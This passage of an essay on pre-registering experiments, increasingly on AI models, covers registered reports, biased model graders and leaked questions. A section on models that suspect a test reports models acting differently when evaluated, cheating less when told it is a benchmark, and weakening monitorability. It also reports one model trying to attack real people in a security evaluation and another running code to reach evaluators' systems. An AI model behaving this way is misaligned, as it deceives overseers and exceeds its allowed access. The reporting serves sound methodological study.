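| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | 69% | 68% |
| *Brain Association Studies in 2024* | 81% | 97% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because each team counted positive results differently. The last row, for example, gives the share of studies with at least one significant association, and a study that tests many associations can easily find one.

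The gap in the first row is very large, but it can't all be attributed to having a plan. Journals can't reject a registered report for its results, so the format also removes publication bias. Researchers may also choose the format for different kinds of work, such as repeating a finding they doubt. Scheel and colleagues consider a reduction in publication bias or false positives a plausible factor.

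Van den Akker and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of ordinary registration. They found no statistically significant difference between registered and unregistered studies, although average effects were somewhat smaller in the registered ones (a correlation of 0.29 against 0.36). This result doesn't fit well with Vaccaro's summary of the early evidence, that registered studies report smaller effects and more null results.

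The tie doesn't rule out an effect of registration. The 99% confidence interval for the positive rate among registered studies runs from roughly 55% to 79%. The team also measured the two groups differently. In registered studies, they counted the results that matched a hypothesis in the plan. Unregistered studies had no plan, so the team counted every result that wasn't a check or labelled exploratory. That includes minor results, which are probably positive less often than the main one. This may be why the team's figure for unregistered studies is so much lower than the 96% in the first row.

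The registered studies were also larger, with a median sample of 216 against 116. Larger studies detect more real effects, so registration could have reduced false positives while bigger samples added true ones, leaving the total unchanged. Adjusting for sample size did not change the result, but van den Akker and colleagues describe that as a crude test. The share of positive results is also a poor measure of bias because it falls both when researchers stop p-hacking and when they test worse ideas.

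Positive results in parapsychology are easier to interpret for readers who doubt that psychic abilities exist, because those readers can assume that all such results are false. Wiseman and Watt cite research showing that an early forerunner of registered reports in the field contained fewer significant results than ordinary journal articles.

Registration may have benefits besides reducing bias. In the matched sample, 55% of registered studies based their sample size on a power analysis, a calculation of how many participants a study needs to detect an effect, compared with 23% of the others. This difference may arise because careful researchers are more likely to register. Critics worry that registered studies are harder to publish. The journals took about as long to accept registered studies as the others (258 days against 269), but these figures exclude studies that no journal accepted.

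### Registration with and without an analysis plan

Economists often register a trial without depositing an analysis plan, so researchers can compare registration with and without one. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, examined 15,992 test results from 314 papers on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before completion, 44 of them with an analysis plan.

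The team checked whether results cluster just on the significant side of the 5% threshold. If nobody p-hacks and journals ignore significance, the number of results shouldn't jump there. Registration alone made no detectable difference, since results from registered trials were 2 percentage points less likely to land on the significant side (p = 0.449). Among registered trials, however, results were about 10 points less likely to land on that side if the trial had a plan.

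A second method estimates how much likelier a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one:

| Trials | Advantage of a significant result |
|---|---|
| Not registered | 1.67 times |
| Registered, all | 1.65 times |
| Registered without a plan | 2.09 times |
| Registered with a plan | 1.38 times |

These figures fit the argument that a registration constrains researchers only if it is detailed. But part of the contrast arises because registered trials without a plan look worse than unregistered trials. In the test for clustering, trials with a plan were not significantly better than unregistered ones. Filing a short registry entry seems unlikely to make research worse, so the groups probably differ in other ways. For example, some economists may register only because a journal requires it. Brodeur and colleagues also decided to compare trials with and without plans after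 other researchers suggested it, and they label that analysis exploratory.

Many of the registrations could not have constrained much. Some listed an outcome as broad as "health outcomes", which would cover almost anything a medical survey measures. About a third of the estimates in the registered papers were for outcomes the registration didn't mention, and eight papers reported no registered outcome at all.

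### Papers that depart from their plans without saying so

Economics journals don't generally expect authors to point out such additions. Psychology journals more often do, but authors there have also failed to disclose changes to their plans. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked all 27 studies that carried a pre-registration badge in the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation, 15 disclosed some and nine disclosed none.

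In 25 of the 27 cases, a reader who trusted the badge would have been wrong to assume that the researchers had done what they planned. Some of the deviations may have been harmless. These researchers were also among the first psychologists to register, and practice may have improved since.

Brodeur and colleagues summarise an audit in which Franco and colleagues found similar omissions in papers on survey experiments. Franco's team could compare the papers with the original study materials because one programme had run all the surveys. About 40% of the studies didn't report every experimental condition, and about 70% left out some of the outcomes in the questionnaire.

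The most awkward case is a paper on replicability by Protzko and colleagues, who tested 16 new findings using pre-registration and other recommended practices and reported that 86% of the attempts to replicate them succeeded. *Registered report: Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research* cited this as evidence that pre-registration, among other practices, "can drastically increase the replication rate". In September 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the Protzko paper. Protzko and colleagues had stated that their analyses were pre-registered, but the analyses supporting the main claim were not.

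The retraction shows that even experts in research methods can misdescribe their own registrations, and that reviewers can miss it. It doesn't show that the 16 findings were false. It also weakens the case for registration less than it might seem to, because the study was weak evidence for that case even before it was retracted. The study had no comparison group working without registration, and it combined several practices, so nobody could have told which of them produced the high replication rate.

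### Accepting a study before its results exist

Registering a plan can protect the validity of a single test without changing which tests get published. Suppose researchers register 100 studies of effects that don't exist and follow every plan. At a 5% significance threshold, about five will produce a significant result by chance. If journals publish all five but only a fifth of the 95 null results, 24 studies will be published. About 21% of those will report an effect that doesn't exist, compared with 5% of all the studies run, even though every p-value is correct.

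Registered reports address this by moving the decision to publish. Reviewers assess each study twice, once before the data exist and once after the authors have written up the results:

1. The authors submit the research question, methods and analysis plan before they collect data.
2. Reviewers suggest changes, and the journal rejects the plan or accepts it in principle.
3. The authors run the study.
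4. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and identified any deviations, and the journal publishes the paper whatever the results.

In the example, all 100 studies would appear, and only 5% would report a false effect. With ordinary registration, a determined reader could look up the 76 missing studies in the registry if their plans were public. But Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) point out in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research* that registering a study with null results makes it discoverable, not more likely to be published. The registry entry for an unpublished study may also contain only the researchers' plan and no results.

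Early review also lets reviewers correct a faulty design before the experiment is run. For experiments on AI systems, it might make secret trial runs less useful, because reviewers might ask for different questions or a second model, and a result found in private might not hold after the change. However, a researcher could run the revised plan in private as well and withdraw the paper if it failed.

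### Attempts in machine learning and language research

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 that tried a version of this format. Researchers submitted proposals without results, reviewers judged the idea and the planned experiments, and those whose proposals were accepted then ran the experiments. Both workshops led to published proceedings, so some machine-learning researchers were willing to work this way. But the main conference continued to review finished papers, and without a comparison group, the workshops could not show whether early acceptance led to more null results or more reliable findings.

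In 2021, *Preregistering NLP research* proposed sets of questions for researchers to answer beforehand for different kinds of paper on language technology. For an experiment, they would state their hypotheses, their settings, and how they will divide the data. For an error analysis, in which people sort the mistakes in a sample of a system's outputs, they would state what mistakes they expect, how they will choose the sample, and how many judges will read it. Researchers already have expectations when they begin an error analysis, and writing them down makes it easier to recognise a surprise.

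The paper also recommended registered reports, though it said that no journal in the field was known to offer them. It argued that early acceptance would relieve the pressure to publish quickly, because researchers would no longer fear that a rival might publish first. It conceded that much of the field lacks theories from which to derive hypotheses, so some researchers may have little to register. Gelman and Loken had similarly written that registration hardly seemed possible for most of their own projects, because they learned so much by looking at the data. For such cases, the paper suggested exploring freely and then registering a follow-up on a new test set, or registering only the human evaluation of outputs.

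Visualisation researchers, who also test software on users, have been slow to adopt pre-registration. Besançon and colleagues expect it to be useful for controlled experiments and performance benchmarks, but less useful for design work, where the aims change as the work proceeds. They registered their own plan to summarise a panel discussion with GPT-4o, including the exact prompts, and disclosed that they later added an instruction to one prompt. The summary left out some important arguments, so they wrote another by hand.

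Slow acceptance by journals is a particular obstacle to registered reports on AI. The psychology papers in van den Akker and colleagues' sample took more than eight months from submission to acceptance, whereas the wait for the next eligible model under Thomas and colleagues' protocol was usually less than two weeks. A plan that names today's model could be out of date before a journal accepts it. Journals could instead accept a plan that follows Thomas and colleagues' protocol and gives a rule for choosing a future model.

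### What venues and laboratories require

As of late 2026, pre-registration of experiments on AI systems appears to be voluntary at the major AI conferences and laboratories. In a 2026 paper at one of those conferences, Vaccaro still asked venues to encourage or require it. At a minimum, Vaccaro wants authors to say whether they registered a study and, if not, to justify that choice. Reviewers would ask how many configurations the authors tried and treat unregistered results as exploratory or preliminary. Vaccaro also suggests that venues create separate tracks for registered studies and that funders consider making registration a condition of grants.

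Some AI experiments already fall under the registration rules of other fields. Major medical journals require registration of clinical trials, which would include a trial that assigns patients to be treated with or without an AI tool. The American Economic Association's journals require it for field experiments, such as one that gives a random half of a company's staff an AI assistant. Neither rule normally covers an experiment whose only subject is a chatbot.

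The economists' experience suggests that the wording of a rule matters. Their association's journals had required registration since January 2018, but Brodeur and colleagues found that only 35% of the test results in those journals came from trials registered before they ended. Some of the papers may have been submitted before the rule took effect, but a rule without a deadline also lets authors register once they have their results. For AI experiments, even a deadline at the end of data collection would help little, because the whole experiment may take ten minutes. A useful rule would require a detailed plan before the first official run. However, Brodeur and colleagues warn that plans might stop signaling credible research once journals demand them from everyone, since reluctant authors could file vague ones.

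No study has measured whether registration changes which results AI researchers publish, or how often those results hold up. The nearest evidence comes from Hofman and colleagues, who watched six doctoral students use their registration template for predictive models. Just after filling it in, the students were asked what they would do if the final test went badly. Three described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the result if they didn't report it fully, which the template is designed to prevent. The question was hypothetical, and the study had no comparison group working without the template.

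AI researchers could get better evidence than psychologists have, because their experiments are so cheap to repeat. Someone could sample registered and unregistered experiments on models that are still available, rerun them with new questions, and compare the share of findings that hold up in each group. That would measure reliability directly instead of inferring it from the share of positive results. Researchers who choose to register may still differ from those who don't, but a conference could reduce this problem by inviting randomly chosen authors to submit a plan first.

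## Errors that advance commitment does not correct

Pre-registration limits what a researcher can choose after seeing the results, so it can't correct a fault that was in the design from the start. A wrong finding can also replicate every time the experiment is rerun. If a model that grades answers gives them higher scores for a courteous tone, it will do so in the rerun as well.

### A biased grader, used as planned

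Suppose the politeness experiment uses open-ended questions and a language model marks the answers. The chatbot gets 60% right with either wording, but it replies courteously to polite questions and plainly to blunt ones. The grader passes 95% of correct answers in either style, but it also passes 30% of wrong answers in a courteous style and 10% of those in a plain one. The measured score is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 69% for polite questions and 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 61% for blunt ones, an eight-point gap that comes entirely from the grader.

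Random assignment doesn't help here, because the wording does cause the courteous replies that earn higher marks. Collecting more data makes the false result look stronger. A gap of this size gives a p-value of about 0.09 with 200 answers per wording, and about one in ten million with 2,000.

Registering the grader's version and prompt, as Vaccaro's template requires, stops a researcher from switching to a grader that gives a more favorable result. But if the registered grader is biased, a researcher who follows the plan will still get biased scores.

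Zhu and Zhang found a bias of this kind in their own study and partly corrected it. They asked a model whether a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and it had to reply "A" or "B". The choice of which letter meant "correct" biased the readings as strongly as the signal they were trying to measure. In the next version, they asked each question twice with the meanings swapped. Let s be the log-odds of "correct" that the solution itself deserves, and b the model's preference for the letter A:

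reading when A means correct: z₁ = s + b

reading when B means correct: z₂ = s − b

The average of the two readings is s, and half their difference is b, the preference for the letter A. If s and b are both 0.5, a single question gives a probability of 73% or 50%, depending on which option is labelled A, while the average gives 62%. The correction is exact only if the preference for A is equally strong both times.

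Swapping the letters can't show whether a score measures the right thing. In a later test, Zhu and Zhang collected 3,060 judgements using errors of known size. The scores varied with the type of error, not its size, so they would not have measured how wrong an answer was even if a researcher had registered them for that purpose.

A plan can include a check on the grader. People who don't know which condition each answer came from could mark a random sample from each condition, and the researcher could register how large a difference in the grader's error rates between conditions would make her discard its scores. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since many researchers would accept the imaginary grader above, which is right 89% of the time.

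### Registering a set of configurations

Even with a perfect grader, the researcher has tested only one polite wording out of thousands. In the anchoring experiment, the direction of the effect varied among 2,430 configurations. The researcher could follow Vaccaro's suggestion and register a set of configurations with a rule for combining the results.

Suppose the researcher registers five polite wordings and tests each on a separate set of 400 questions, asking every question both politely and bluntly. The gains from politeness are 12, 9, 2, 1 and −4 percentage points, so the average is 4 and the median is 2. Politeness would pass a rule based on the average but fail one that requires every wording to help. Both rules are defensible, so she has to choose between them before she sees the numbers. She could also register a specification curve, which plots every result in order of size. This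 shows readers the full spread, but they still need a rule to decide whether politeness helps.

She also has to decide whether the average describes only these five wordings or polite wordings in general. If wording changes the correctness of a fifth of the answers, as in the earlier paired example, the 95% confidence interval for the average of these five is about 2 to 6 points. If she treats them as a sample from all polite wordings, the interval is about −4 to 12, because five is a small sample and the effects differ widely. Asking more questions would narrow the first interval but hardly affect the second, which she could narrow by testing more wordings.

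The second interval also assumes that she drew the wordings at random, and wordings that one person thinks up are not a random sample. She could instead build a large pool by a fixed procedure and let a randomness beacon choose from it. The conclusion would then apply to the pool, but not to wordings the procedure never produces, other languages or models she left out. She could still test the pool privately before registering it, just as she could test a single prompt.

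Committing to three models in advance and reporting the results for all of them prevents selective reporting, but it doesn't make those models representative of language models in general.

### Models that suspect a test

Every configuration in a registered set is still a test, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of rounds in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI publication.

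That figure comes from one model in one test, and a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. A low figure would not have been reassuring either, because models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

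How often a model suspects it is being tested matters less to an experimenter than whether the suspicion changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic reported much more about how often Mythos 5.2 suspected a test than about the effect on its behaviour. Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, but said little about how large the changes were or whether they made the model look better or worse.

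Other evidence suggests that the direction varies:

- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative.
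- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for shifted its performance substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the other if it was wrong.
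- Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which a model tried to attack real people during a security evaluation. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Suspecting a test can therefore make behaviour worse.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, but it doesn't remove the effects of being in a test, because both groups are in it. If being in the test adds the same amount t to both groups' results, the measured difference is (treated + t) − (control + t), and t cancels out. The difference is then correct, but each group's score is still off by t, so a researcher who used either score to estimate how often a model cheats in real use would get the wrong answer.

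The difference is also wrong if the test changes how strongly the treatment works. Suppose a researcher tests whether a warning reduces cheating, and the warning always halves the rate. The table uses Fable 5.2's two rates for the groups without a warning and, for illustration, treats the higher one as the rate in ordinary use.

| Setting | No warning | Warning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 34% | 17% | 17 points |
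| Model believes it is in a test | 7% | 3.5% | 3.5 points |

A perfectly randomised experiment on a suspicious model would measure a reduction of 3.5 points, about a fifth of the real reduction. The warning might also make the model more suspicious. The two groups would then differ in suspicion too, and part of the measured effect would disappear in ordinary use.

A researcher can study whether suspicion of a test changes the effect of a warning by randomising the signs of a test as well as the warning, which gives four groups instead of two. If the warning works equally well with and without an explicit statement that this is a test, suspicion is less of a concern. But a model may suspect a test without being told, so the comparison can miss part of the effect. Comparing the results with real use, as Hsu and Arnesen do, is more informative, but researchers usually have to work for the company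 that runs the model to get the data.

### Plans and questions that models can read

A public plan lets outsiders criticise the design before the experiment begins, but it can also expose the questions to the model. If the researcher posts the politeness questions with their answer key, a company might collect the page as training data for a later model, or a chatbot with web access might find it during the experiment.

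Suppose the chatbot has learned the answers to half the questions and gets those right regardless of wording. If politeness would otherwise raise accuracy by 10 points, the measured gain is only 5 points. In general, if the chatbot has learned a share m of the answers, an effect D shrinks to (1 − m) × D. Memorization also raises both groups' scores, which makes the chatbot look more capable and politeness look less useful than they are. The effect of a leaked hypothesis is harder to predict, because a model exposed to the prediction might behave as predicted.

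Leaks through training are probably a small risk when the next eligible model comes out ten days after registration, since a new page is unlikely to reach its training data in time. They matter more for someone who repeats the experiment a year later. To prevent or detect leaks during the run, the researcher can turn off web access or log every page the model opens. A model with internet access may not stick to ordinary searches. AISI describes one that ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, during an evaluation that a setup error had made impossible to solve.

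A salted hash keeps the plan hidden until the experiment is over, but nobody can criticise the plan before then, and the researcher may have hashed several plans. Registries face a similar trade-off. The blog post *The paper is the preregistration of the replication* quotes AsPredicted's explanation that it lets plans stay private because fewer researchers would register if every plan eventually became public. The post expresses doubt about this and argues that openness should make registration more attractive.

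For most AI experiments, the best compromise is to publish the hypotheses, the analysis and the number of questions, and to seal only the questions and the answer key until the run is over. Readers can then criticise most of the design, and the researcher can't quietly change the prediction. If the hypothesis itself could influence the model, the researcher can deposit the whole plan privately with a registry that will release it on a fixed date. Under either arrangement, a company that hosts the model can still see the questions, because the researcher has to send them to it. Once the questions are public, anyone repeating the experiment on a later model should write new ones.

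### Does it matter when a hypothesis was stated?

Some methodologists think registration gets too much credit even when researchers follow their plans. Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that a statistical test is informative only if the statistical model closely matches the theory behind it. They think registration can't repair a weak match, and they see little reason to expect it to lead researchers to better theories.

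An earlier draft went further, claiming that problems such as multiple testing "only exist when hypotheses are effectively chosen at random" (quoted by BETA, the Australian government's behavioural economics team). The argument is that a strong theory determines which comparison to make, so the researcher has little freedom to abuse. The argument is also that the date of a hypothesis doesn't affect its support, because the data fit it equally well whether she wrote it down before or after collecting them. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) adds that sticking to a faulty plan can invalidate a result that a sensible departure would have saved.

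The psychologist Daniël Lakens and others reply that registration lets readers judge how severe a test was. A test is severe if a false claim would probably fail it. Readers can't work this out from the data alone, because it depends on what else the researcher would have counted as a success. Rubin (2025) questions this defence. He notes that the distinction between confirmatory and exploratory analysis has no agreed formal definition, and argues that a plan is little help in judging severity if researchers may depart from it after seeing the data.

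Critics and defenders of pre-registration agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Unpacking the Disagreement*, Donkin and Szollosi say they called it "redundant" because it doesn't distinguish good science from bad. In *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, on Bayesian Spectacles, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers accepts almost all of their main arguments but defends pre-registration as a practical tool against bias. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who strongly favour pre-registration, wrote in 2021 that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science, and said the same of random assignment.

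Suppose two researchers publish the same politeness result, with the same wording, the same answers and a p-value of 0.04. One registered that wording and ran a single test. The other tried twenty wordings, each on fresh questions, reported only the one that gave a significant result, and wrote her hypothesis afterwards. Assume a real effect would produce a significant result 80% of the time. The first researcher's success is 16 times as likely if politeness helps as if it doesn't (80% against 5%). The second researcher would get at least one significant result 64% of the time if no wording had an effect, and almost always if they all did, so her success is only about 1.6 times as likely if politeness helps as if it doesn't.

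The date didn't cause this difference. If the second researcher had disclosed all twenty tests, readers could have allowed for them without any registration. If a theory had specified that one wording, she would have had no reason to try the other nineteen. But no theory of language models is precise enough to determine whether a prompt should say "please" or "would you kindly", what temperature to use, or how to score refusals. BETA makes the same point about research on people, where even a good theory rarely determines how to handle outliers or missing data. Lakens's side therefore has the better argument about how far to trust the p-value. When a search takes little effort and readers can't see it, the date of a plan is useful evidence of how much searching took place, although private trial runs weaken that evidence.

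Szollosi and colleagues have the better argument about what the result means. Suppose the first researcher's theory is that polite questions in the training data tended to get more careful answers. Her successful registered prediction supports that theory, but it equally supports the explanation that any extra words would help, since polite prompts are longer. To distinguish the two explanations, she would have to add a neutral wording of the same length.

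Zhu and Zhang's study also gives reason to doubt that registration makes researchers think harder. They wrote a detailed plan without noticing that the differences between the candidates they asked a model to rank were about ten million times smaller than the noise in its scores. Even a simulated design with 748,000 calls failed in all 500 attempts.
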